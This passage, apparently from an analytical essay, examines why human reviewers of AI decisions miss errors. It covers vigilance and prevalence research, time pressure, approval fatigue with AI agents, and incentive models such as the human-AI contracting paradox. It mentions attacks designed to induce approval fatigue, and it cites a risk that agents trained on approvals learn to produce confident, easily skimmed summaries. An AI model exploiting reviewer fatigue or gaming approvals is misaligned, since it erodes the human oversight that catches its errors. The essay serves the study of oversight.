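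Older research on vigilance supports this. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which the probability of a signal affected only the criterion, meaning how willing watchers were to report one. Performance also declines over the course of a watch, but how it declines depends on the task. In slow tasks, which include reviewing files at two and a half minutes each, watchers mostly become less willing to report a signal. In fast tasks where they must hold a standard of comparison in memory, they also become less able to recognise one.

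These findings support the claim that people miss more errors when errors are rare, but they fit poorly with the underload objection's explanation that attention lapses. If attention had lapsed, sensitivity should have fallen, because a reviewer who isn't taking in the file can't tell a good decision from a bad one. In most of these experiments, sensitivity did not fall noticeably. The objection's conclusion might still be right, but the misses would have a different cause.

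An office could tell the two apart if it knew which decisions were wrong. If the reviewer catches fewer errors and also objects to fewer correct decisions, her criterion for objecting has probably become stricter. If she catches fewer errors but objects to correct decisions as often as before, she has become worse at distinguishing errors from correct decisions.

### Does it matter whether the reviewer learns how she did?

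In many laboratory studies, searchers are told after each picture whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback increases the shift in criterion by nearly one standard deviation. Their explanation is that when targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that no target was present, so searchers learn to expect none.

The benefits reviewer gets almost no feedback. If she approves a wrong decision, she may hear about it months later through an appeal, or never. So the laboratory figures probably overstate the effect for her. The effect would not vanish, since the average shift was almost twice as large as the difference that feedback made. But some studies without feedback found no strict shift, including two that Caruso and colleagues describe, one on spotting road hazards and one on identifying cancerous blood cells.

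Without feedback, people can instead start to flag more items as errors. Levari and colleagues asked volunteers to categorize a series of items that varied along a continuous scale. As one category became rarer, the volunteers began to include items that they would earlier have left out. Similarly, a caseworker who hardly ever sees a wrongful refusal might start to treat a clumsy sentence in the decision letter as an error. She would then catch more real errors but also raise many more unnecessary objections. Researchers have found this shift in tasks where people classify one item at a time, but not reliably in visual search.

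A claims reviewer has to both search a file for discrepancies and classify each one as an error or a permissible judgement, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

### When automation seldom fails

Automation researchers have asked a slightly different question, whether people stop checking a machine that works well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the classic experiment. Forty people did simulated flight tasks while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any it failed to handle. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures.

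This experiment compared steady reliability with fluctuating reliability. A system that fails at a steady and rather high rate could produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rare failures. Later writers still often cite it as proof that reliable automation makes people complacent.

In another condition, monitoring the system was the participants' only task. Parasuraman and colleagues report that detection was then very efficient and did not depend on whether reliability was constant or variable. This is a serious problem for applying the experiment to full-time reviewers, because a caseworker who only checks the AI's decisions resembles the participants who had no trouble. The participants who did have trouble are more like a caseworker who checks decisions between phone calls and her own cases, and she is not underloaded.

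*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies that came closer to the levels of reliability found in practice. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring a display for failures. In the second study, they had to detect a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and with highly reliable systems their monitoring got worse as they gained experience. This supports the premise better than the 1993 experiment does, because reliability itself made the difference. But as in that experiment, participants had another task that demanded their attention.

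Competition for attention may therefore be part of the explanation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. If that is right, an office might help its reviewers more by removing other duties than by adding them.

### How similar is reading case files?

A vigil like Mackworth's is a poor model of file review. The double step lasts only a moment, and a watcher who misses it can't look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays on the display until the reader chooses to move on, and the same is true of a benefits claim. In a vigil, a person who has stopped paying attention does nothing, which counts as reporting no signal. A reviewer has to approve or change each decision, so she at least has to notice that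 there is a file in front of her.

It is unclear how much it helps to make reviewers respond to every case. Searchers in the prevalence experiments had to respond to every picture, and they still missed many rare targets. They may have pressed the "nothing here" key out of habit before they had finished looking. If so, making people wait before they answer should help. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a series of seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues made people respond more slowly without improving their detection of rare targets.

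Visual search is a better model, though it differs from file review in several ways that could matter. A searcher typically spends seconds on a picture, knows what a gun or a tumour looks like, and hasn't seen an AI's answer. A reviewer spends minutes on a file, sees the AI's answer before she starts, and is looking for an error that could be a wrong date of birth, a misread tenancy or a rule that changed last month. Some of these errors also involve no perceptual uncertainty. If the office's software has multiplied a weekly income by 12 to get an annual one, a reviewer who does the sum will find the mistake however rare such mistakes are, so rarity can only cause her to miss it by making her less likely to do the sum.

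For errors like that, the decision to stop looking probably matters more than the criterion for objecting. In the leading account of the prevalence effect, searchers have a separate threshold for giving up on a picture, and the eye-tracking results suggest that rarity affects this threshold too. I expect the effect to be especially strong for file reviewers, because they can leave so much of a file unopened.

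### Experiments with AI advisers

Recent experiments on AI advice tend either to vary how often the AI is wrong or to count the errors that people catch, but not both. (A field experiment in which recruiters received better or worse AI did vary its quality, but it is mainly about the incentive to make an effort.)

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether participants saw one, three or five errors. It measured how much they would bid to use the AI, which reflects their willingness to rely on it, not their ability to catch its mistakes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) compared automated aids of low and high reliability in a shape-classification task. It measured how efficiently participants processed the information, and they were more efficient when the aid's cue was valid.

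The most relevant result comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which AI advisers argued for true or false answers. Without feedback, participants found a model that had been wrong on every previous trial as persuasive as one that had always been right. Participants adjusted their trust only when the experimenters told them the correct answers.

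This counts against a simple version of the premise, that people catch errors as long as errors are common. These participants had as many errors to find as anyone could, yet they did not become wary. People have to notice some of a system's errors to become suspicious of it, so frequent errors do not help someone who cannot recognise them. Benefits reviewers should do better, because they know the rules and have the documents. In the same experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants discussed them with the adviser and were already confident of the right answer.

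Other experiments hold the AI's accuracy fixed and measure whether people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw AI advice in four versions of an interface. With the plainest, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With the richest, which added explanations and a breakdown of the advice, they overrode less of both: 35.4% of the wrong advice and 22.6% of the right. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 0.3 for the plainest interface and 0.4 for the richest, so with either one participants were not much better than chance at telling right advice from wrong.

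Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found something similar with 290 participants who judged whether a theme was present in a set of words. An AI that was right 70% of the time made them more willing to say the theme was present, without significantly changing their sensitivity. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but the same criterion as the others. A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, whereas for an overseer it means finding an AI error. Still, both experiments suggest that an AI tool's design can shift a person's criterion, as rarity does, which would make it hard to attribute a reviewer's misses to rarity alone.

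Experts can do considerably better than d′ = 0.4 and still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of which contained an error planted by the researchers. The experts caught 44% of these errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. Missing more than half of the errors would make the review nominal, even though errors were about 50 times as common as in the benefits office.

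On the bell-curve model, the experts' results imply a d′ of about 1.1. If rare errors made them so reluctant to flag ratings that they flagged only 1% of the correct ones, the model predicts that they would catch about 12% of the errors instead of 44%. Testing this prediction would take a lot of work, because at an error rate of 0.5%, an expert has to check about 10,000 ratings to encounter 50 errors. That may be why experimenters so rarely study AI advisers that are almost always right.

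## Is the reviewer underloaded, bored or rushed?

A reviewer who lets most of the AI's errors through may have too little to do. She may also be bored by repetitive work, or have 200 files to review and time for only half of them. Each of these problems can reduce review to a formality, and each calls for a different remedy. In the best-known cases of failed review, heavy workloads and output targets explain more of the failure than underload does.

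### Three ways to approve without looking

An underloaded reviewer's work doesn't take all her attention, so her mind drifts. Suppose most claims in the benefits office are simple and take a minute to check. The reviewer's 200 files then take 200 of the 480 minutes in her day. She has no time pressure and hardly any of the decisions are wrong, so she starts to think about the weekend, and she may still be thinking about it when the day's one wrong decision comes up.

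Work is monotonous when the items and the responses to them are much the same, whatever the pace. A reviewer who has approved 30 near-identical housing claims in a row may approve the 31st out of habit, although it differs in a way she would normally notice. This can happen even when errors are fairly common. The research review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people perform better on a watching task when the targets look more varied, even though variety makes the task harder.

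Time pressure means she has too little time to examine each case, however alert she is. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 96 files in a day, but the office expects 200. If she checks those 96 perfectly and approves the rest unread, she catches about 48% of the errors, which already makes the review nominal. She could instead spend 2.4 minutes on every file, but whether that catches more errors depends on how early in a file they tend to show.

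| Route | How errors get through | Trace in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | Attention drifts because the work doesn't occupy it | Short times per case although no queue is waiting; more misses when errors become scarcer | More active work, or shorter turns at reviewing |
| Monotony | Approving becomes a habit | Equal times for simple and complex files; approvals that rise over the shift and drop after a change of task; misses within runs of similar files | Mixed case types, rotation, breaks |
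| Time pressure | The reviewer decides before she has read the evidence | Too few seconds per case from the first hour of the shift; more misses when the queue is long, whether errors are common or rare | Fewer cases, more staff, no volume targets |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for similar traces when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. These include review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, review times that don't grow as the agent's work becomes more complex, a falling rate of disagreement, and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own.

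A single measurement rarely shows whether a reviewer is underloaded, bored or rushed. A reviewer may spend forty seconds on a file because 300 more are waiting or because they have stopped caring, so the office has to log the length of the queue as well. Approvals that rise through the shift could reflect monotony or tiredness. More misses when errors are scarce are equally consistent with underload and with the stricter criterion people apply before reporting a target when targets are rare.

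The office also has too few errors to compare the reviewer's performance by time of day. Even after she has worked through all 10,000 claims, the 50 errors, grouped by the hour she reviewed them, come to about six for each hour of an eight-hour shift. If she misses four of six at three in the afternoon and three of six at nine in the morning, the office can't conclude anything from the difference.

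Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. If the office dropped the daily quota for two weeks and kept everything else the same, a rushed reviewer should catch more errors and an underloaded one should not. But one reviewer would see only about ten errors in two weeks, so the office would need to test many reviewers or use files whose correct answers it already knew.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people are judged by it. A reviewer who knows her employer counts seconds per file can leave each file open while she looks at her phone.

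### When the cure for one makes another worse

Giving the reviewer fewer cases, the obvious response to nominal review, helps if she is rushed but worsens underload. With 100 files a day instead of 200, the rushed reviewer has 4.8 minutes for each, almost the five she needs. The underloaded reviewer, whose files take one minute each, has only 100 minutes of work in an eight-hour day and encounters a wrong decision every other day instead of every day.

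A second duty, such as answering the phone, may keep an underloaded reviewer awake, but it takes time from a rushed one. In the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, only the people with other tasks had trouble noticing failures. Breaks also reduce the time for each file if the quota stays the same. Four 15-minute breaks cut it from 2.4 minutes to 2.1.

Hallsworth's essay on the psychology of supervising AI, *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, draws a similar contrast. He calls the strain of checking too much AI output a "verification burden", and the passivity that comes from too little stimulation "vigilance atrophy". He suggests reducing the burden by limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and setting aside working time when people don't have to oversee AI. To counter the atrophy, he suggests that people deliberately practise the tasks the AI has taken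 over, and that employers try to give the job some professional meaning again.

His evidence for the burden is a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers who use AI, in which a high degree of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. For the atrophy, he relies on older research on automation and on a forecast, plausible but not yet confirmed, about radiologists who sign off most of the scans an AI has already read.

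Hallsworth points out that both problems can affect the same person on the same day. A benefits reviewer might face a backlog on Monday morning and have almost nothing to do by Thursday afternoon. A fixed daily caseload would be too high on one day and too low on the other. He also fears that people could become too exhausted to catch errors and then stop caring whether they do.

### Is a dull watch too easy or too hard?

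Psychologists disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement, the decline in how well people detect signals the longer they keep watch. Some blame underload, arguing that monotonous tasks bore people, who gradually withdraw their effort and start thinking about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and in which they reported more off-task thoughts over time. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* adds two studies with 730 participants in total. But an association doesn't establish which came first, since people may also let their minds wander because they are worn out.

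The other camp thinks that watching is hard work because sustained attention uses up limited mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed the evidence and favoured this account. People rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and higher still when the task requires more processing. They feel more distressed and less engaged afterwards. Ultrasound measurements during such tasks also show changes in the brain that accompany the drop in performance.

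*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested the underload account directly. Sixty-four students played factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Twenty times a minute, an image of a part appeared for a fifth of a second, and one part in 20 was damaged. Half of the students pressed a key whenever they saw a damaged part. The other half pressed it for every good part and not for damaged ones. Other psychologists had designed this second version to make responding routine and therefore mindless.

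Detection fell over time in both versions, and the students rated the workload of both almost the same, towards the upper end of the scale. This counts against the idea that inspectors fail because they withdraw their effort, since the routine version should then have felt like less work. Students who had only sorted cards rated their workload much lower and were less distressed.

This counts against the view that inspectors simply switch off, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 16 students rated the workload of each version, and the card sorting lasted four minutes. The students also gave their ratings at the end, when "hard work" might have meant the struggle to concentrate on something very dull. *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004) found lower ratings on the same scale. People rated the workload of a 40-minute watch only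 in the middle, though their frustration rose steadily. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* argues that early underload theories, which blamed low arousal, could not explain why people find watching so tiring, but that theories based on mind wandering can.

If watching exhausts people, making the task more demanding should increase the decrement, but if watching bores them, a more demanding task should reduce it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments that support each prediction.

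The experiment that most resembles human review is by Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019), *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*. In it, 131 students spent two hours supervising four simulated drones, with only about two tasks a minute. On the surveillance tasks, they had to confirm or change the software's recommendation. The software was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

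On the harder surveillance task, telling enemy tanks from friendly ones, the students became less accurate over the two hours, especially with the less reliable software. They also confirmed its recommendations less often. The underload objection would instead lead us to expect the sharpest decline among those with the fewest errors to find, and a drift towards approving everything. But even the more reliable software was wrong about once in every seven or eight recommendations, so all the students had plenty of errors to find.

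Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, argue that neither account explains all the findings. Their alternative, as Hemmerich and colleagues describe it, is that people have as much mental capacity at the end of a watch as at the beginning, but lose control over where it goes. Mind wandering is the mind's default state, and holding attention on the task takes executive control, which weakens with time. More and more capacity therefore goes to unrelated thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues report mixed evidence. One study found that people whose control declined more also became somewhat less vigilant, though the correlation was small, and another found no decline in control at all. (Other theories hold that people weigh the task against more rewarding uses of their attention, which makes the lapse closer to a choice.)

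Some psychologists place underload and overload at opposite ends of one scale. They hold that performance improves as workload rises to a moderate level and then gets worse, which gives a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which vigilance declined sharply under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, and they note that researchers have not always been able to replicate this. The curve is also hard to use in an office, because managers who don't know a reviewer's best workload can explain any bad result by saying she had too little to do or too much.

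This dispute makes "underload objection" a somewhat misleading name. If Warm and colleagues are right, the third premise is false, because reviewing is demanding. The reviewer could still miss most of the errors, but the cause would be fatigue from hours of concentration rather than the AI's reliability. She would tire whether one decision in five was wrong or one in 200, and she would need rest more than stimulation. If Thomson and colleagues are right, she has spare capacity but cannot keep her attention on the files, which is fairly close to what the objection says. The name can still be used for the claim that people review badly when errors are rare, as long as nobody takes it as evidence that the work is easy.

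It is also unclear how well any of these theories apply to a benefits office, since they mostly explain a decline over a session of an hour or two, not why a reviewer is already approving files unread at nine in the morning. Hemmerich and colleagues mention research on mammogram readers whose ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline with time. They also discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose the task and control its pace, and reply that drivers of automated cars and people on surveillance duty show similar declines. A caseworker usually has more control over her pace than either group, and such control seems to help.

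### What went wrong in the known cases?

In Poland's profiling of job seekers, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to the EDPS, the client advisers also had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to check. Time pressure was therefore part of the problem, along with a lack of authority and information. Nothing in this account suggests that the advisers had too little to do.

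Australia's Robodebt is a clearer case of time pressure, because staff had targets for the number of debt notices but also had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the system. The EDPS describes the result as widespread injustice, which is hard to reconcile with a system that was almost never wrong. A more stimulating task would have done little for these employees, who needed a different target.

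In content moderation, an automated system flags a post as potentially harmful and a person must judge it within seconds. At five seconds each, a moderator would judge 5,760 posts in eight hours. The work may well be monotonous, since she makes the same kind of judgment thousands of times, but it is demanding. The EDPS notes that moderators see graphic violence and child abuse material, often without psychological support.

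The same problem is worse in bulk denial of insurance claims. If a doctor signs 300 refusals in ten minutes, she has two seconds for each. She cannot read a patient's history in that time, whether she is bored, tired or alert. The log of her signatures could show that the review was nominal without anyone counting the wrong refusals.

### Approving an agent's requests

People who approve an AI agent's requests one after another are the hardest to classify. A coding agent, for example, may ask its user for permission to run a command, then to change a file, then to run another command. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who keep getting such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this as a core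 vulnerability. Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause it.

An informed approval takes far more than a click, although the reviewer looks underloaded at first because one click is enough to approve a request and most requests are presumably harmless. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a team of five AI agents had to answer a quiz question about which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a user half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

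A reviewer who reads only the answer to save time can miss mistakes in how it was produced. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to compute the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's data for the whole group, and by chance the numbers came out close enough to pass. The scientists discovered this only when they went through the agent's steps.

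Approval fatigue therefore seems to come more from volume and monotony than from underload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise lists agents producing output faster than humans can review it as a main cause of failed oversight. The user also has her own work to finish, and every request interrupts it. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent, which is close to the underload objection. But the failure in the fly experiment was instead hard to spot because the result looked right.

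Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting agents take some actions without asking, and grouping related actions so that the user can review them together. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts. Fewer requests would help a user who is rushed or bored. If only harmless requests were removed, she would have just as many to refuse, and they would make up a larger share of what she reviews.

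Mitchell and colleagues also worry about what happens if developers train an agent using approvals as a sign that it did well. Tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so the agent would learn to produce more of them, and users would then read even less. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

### Where are the underloaded reviewers?

The EDPS's closest example to underload is a March 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to supervise the car, was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was supervising. Since the car did the driving, she probably had long stretches with nothing to do. But her job, like that of Bainbridge's operators,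 was to monitor a continuous process rather than to approve individual decisions.

None of the cases of human review is a clear example of underload, then. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it may seem, because failed review usually becomes known through a scandal, which requires many victims. If the reviewer in the benefits office missed 45 of the 50 errors, only 45 of 10,000 claimants would receive a wrong decision. Those who lost money might appeal individually, and nobody would have much reason to examine the reviewer's work.

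## Why would a sensible reviewer stop checking a reliable system?

Checking takes effort, and the more reliable the AI is, the less likely any one check is to change the outcome. An alert reviewer with plenty of time may therefore stop checking because it isn't worth the effort. This economic version of the objection doesn't depend on lapses of attention or on which theory of the vigilance decrement is right. If Warm and colleagues are right that watching for rare errors is exhausting, each check takes more effort and the argument is stronger.

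### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Suppose the benefits office pays the reviewer a bonus B for every claim that ends with the right outcome. Checking a file takes time and effort that she values at c. The AI is wrong in a share e of its decisions, and when she checks a wrong decision, she corrects it with probability h. For simplicity, assume she never turns a right decision into a wrong one.

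If she approves a file unread, the outcome is right with probability 1 − e, so she can expect (1 − e)B. If she checks it, the outcome is right with probability 1 − e + eh, and she can expect (1 − e + eh)B − c. The difference is ehB − c, so checking pays only if

B ≥ c / (e × h)

The table assumes that a check costs her €0.50 and corrects 80% of errors.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking pay | Errors corrected in 10,000 claims | Total bonuses paid |
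|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €12.50 | 400 of 500 | about €124,000 |
| 0.5% | €125 | 40 of 50 | about €1.25 million |
| 0.05% | €1,250 | 4 of 5 | about €12.5 million |

The effort itself is cheap. Checking all 10,000 files costs her €5,000 at any error rate, and an office that could see whether she had really checked would only have to pay her that. The bonuses are so large because the office sees outcomes and not effort. At an error rate of 0.5%, it pays for 9,990 right outcomes, and the AI would have produced 9,950 of them without her. (Whether the effort would be worth buying is a separate question, which depends on what a wrong decision costs the claimant.)

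Her choice depends only on the difference between her pay for a right outcome and for a wrong one, so the office could instead deduct €125 from her salary for each wrong decision that gets through. If she checked every file, she would let ten errors through and lose €1,250. If she checked none, she would lose €6,250, and the €5,000 difference just covers her effort. This scheme is far cheaper for the office, but few employees would accept it. The office would also have to find out which of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, and if it could do that easily, it would not need a reviewer. It could recheck a random tenth of the files, but each deduction would then have to be €1,250, and even a careful reviewer could be unlucky and lose that amount several times.

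A sensible person may even follow an AI that is right less often than she is. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. She accepts the AI's answer unless her own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of her effort divided by the stakes. If the effort costs €0.50 and the stakes are €10, that margin is five percentage points, so she will accept an AI that is right 86% of the time even though she would be right 90% of the time herself.

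### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general theorem. They assume that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate, cares only about pay and effort, and chooses how hard to check. Checking harder catches more errors, but each increase in effort is more burdensome than the last and catches fewer additional errors. The employer cannot see her effort and pays her only for accuracy, and her pay cannot fall below zero.

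If a reviewer is paid a fixed bonus for each right outcome, keeping her effort above any given level costs at least a constant divided by the error rate. When errors become ten times rarer, this minimum cost rises tenfold.

Yin and colleagues also prove that more complicated schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers, become unaffordable as the error rate e approaches zero. But the minimum payment they prove necessary for these schemes rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/e. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it rises by about 43% when the error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. How serious the paradox is at realistic error rates may therefore depend a lot on the contract. Their solution is to pay reviewers for catching errors that the employer has planted, since the AI's reliability doesn't affect how often those occur.

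A summary of Bastani and Cachon's research from Wharton lists three things an organisation might rationally do instead of paying reviewers to stay vigilant: limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It might do any of these even if pairing a good AI with a diligent reviewer would produce the best outcomes.

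Choosing a less reliable AI can make sense within limits. With the AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time, the benefits office can pay €1.25 million and end up with ten wrong decisions, or drop the reviewer and end up with 50. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time needs a bonus of only €31.25, or about €311,000 in total, and leaves 40 wrong decisions after review. An office that wants fewer than 50 errors but can't afford €1.25 million might choose it. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time would leave 100 errors after review, twice as many as the best AI makes on its own. If reviewers correct 80% of errors, the worse AI with review leaves fewer errors than the better one alone only if its error rate is less than five times as high.

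Other economists have reached similar conclusions with different models. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show that an organisation that wants effort from its staff is more likely to let them decide and to invest less in the AI's reliability. According to Colliard and Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (2025), better AI can raise finance workers' pay, because investments succeed more often even when the worker shirks. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that firms may give up on careful work and offer badly paid jobs that require little effort, even where careful work would create more value. A job that consists of clicking "approve" would be an example.

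Making inspection faster or easier for people will also improve outcomes, Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Halving c halves the bonus, but the office would have to cut c to a tenth to offset a tenfold fall in the error rate.

However, checking less can sometimes improve total performance. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the AI's ability accurately, then as it improves she spends less effort on each project and completes more of them, and total performance rises. If she overrates the AI, she withdraws effort too quickly, and a better AI can lower total performance. A benefits reviewer can't spend the effort she saves on other work if her whole job is to review the AI's files.

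### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known test of these ideas is a field experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters online to decide which applicants for a software engineering job to interview. Each recruiter judged 44 applications solely on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which decisions were right.

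He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three had AIs that were right about 75%, about 85% and 100% of the time. He told the recruiters roughly how accurate their AI was, and they practised on 12 applications with feedback. The main results come from the other 32 applications. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

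| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | about 75.4% | about 74.4% |
| Score that also counts confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | about 7.37 | about 7.16 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | about 30 | about 19 |
| Followed the AI's advice | – | about 53% | about 74% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a statistically significant difference. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to reveal more information about the applicant. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the gap arose because the worse AI slowed people down, not because the better AI made them hurry.

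This is roughly what the formula predicts. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, each right decision was worth about 62 cents. A careful look that corrected 80% of the AI's errors would then have been worth 12.5 cents with the 75% AI and 7.5 cents with the 85% AI. At the recruiters' average hourly rate, ten more seconds of their time cost about 11 cents, so the extra time was worthwhile only with the 75% AI. The 80% is a guess, probably a generous one, so the close match may be luck.

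### Did the better AI make the decisions worse?

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with better AI were less accurate, and others have repeated this claim. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that both groups made about the same share of right decisions. The gap was one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.5, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a few points in either direction.

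The score that takes confidence into account did differ between the two groups, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on which recruiter characteristics Dell'Acqua adjusted for. Since both groups were right about equally often, the group with the worse AI must have been surer when they were right or less sure when they were wrong. This is useful to an employer who uses the confidence ratings, but it makes no difference to an applicant who is turned down.

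Collins thinks the more important comparison is with the AI alone. Recruiters using the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it, but their changes lowered this to about 74%. With the 75% AI, their helpful and harmful changes roughly cancelled out. He concludes that for simple predictions like these, it would be better to remove the recruiters than to worry about keeping them attentive.

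So the experiment shows that recruiters spent less time on each case with the better AI and did worse relative to the AI alone, not that better AI leads to fewer right decisions. They were about as accurate as the worse AI on its own, but 11 points less accurate than the better one. They lost those points by overriding the better AI, not by accepting its answers unchecked. They overrode it in about a quarter of cases and were wrong more often than right when they did.

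This is also a problem for Dell'Acqua's theory, in which a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop making an effort. For simplicity, he assumes that a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. When people are less accurate than the AI, their lack of effort does much less harm.

Collins also doubts the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. The two sets of instructions differed in wording as well as percentages. In the instructions, the company was "very pleased" with the candidates the 85% AI had selected but only "pleased" with those of the 75% AI, and the better AI had made "a few" mistakes while the worse one had made "some". Any of these words could have changed how closely the recruiters looked. Even the better AI was wrong about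 30 times as often as the one in the benefits office, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when errors are that rare.

### Duty, liability and reputation

The simple model must leave out some of what motivates people. Most reviewers earn a salary and no bonus for right outcomes, so B is zero, and the formula implies that they would never check anything, however often the AI was wrong. This is false as a general rule, because the radiologists in the study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found 70% of the added cancers when only about 1% of the images showed cancer, presumably without being paid per cancer.

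Liability and reputation are easy to add to this calculation, because they make a wrong outcome worse for the reviewer. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that someone will trace a missed error back to her. To motivate her as much as a €125 bonus, the consequences would have to be as bad for her as losing €2,500. They may well be that bad for a doctor who could be sued, but probably not for a caseworker whose approvals nobody looks at again. Like a bonus, these motives weaken as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.05%, the consequences would have to be as bad for her as losing €25,000.

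Professional duty can work differently, because it may be a duty to check files rather than to catch errors. A caseworker who would be ashamed to sign a file she hadn't read has a reason to read it whether or not it contains an error. If avoiding that shame is worth more than €0.50 to her, she will check every file at any error rate. The economic version would apply to her only if her sense of duty wore off over months of finding almost nothing.

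It is unclear how common such reviewers are. Wharton claims that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but its summary gives no data. Fahn and colleagues assume that workers without extra incentives make only a minimal effort. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time per application with the better AI, even though they had reputations on a freelancing platform to protect and many said their main goal was to satisfy the client. But a one-hour freelance job is a poor test of professional duty.

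There is better evidence that incentives affect how much people rely on AI. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with AI advice. When they offered a bonus for solving images independently, but only on images where the AI was unsure, participants relied less on wrong advice and did better overall. When they offered a bonus on every image, some participants sacrificed accuracy to earn it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI was confident.

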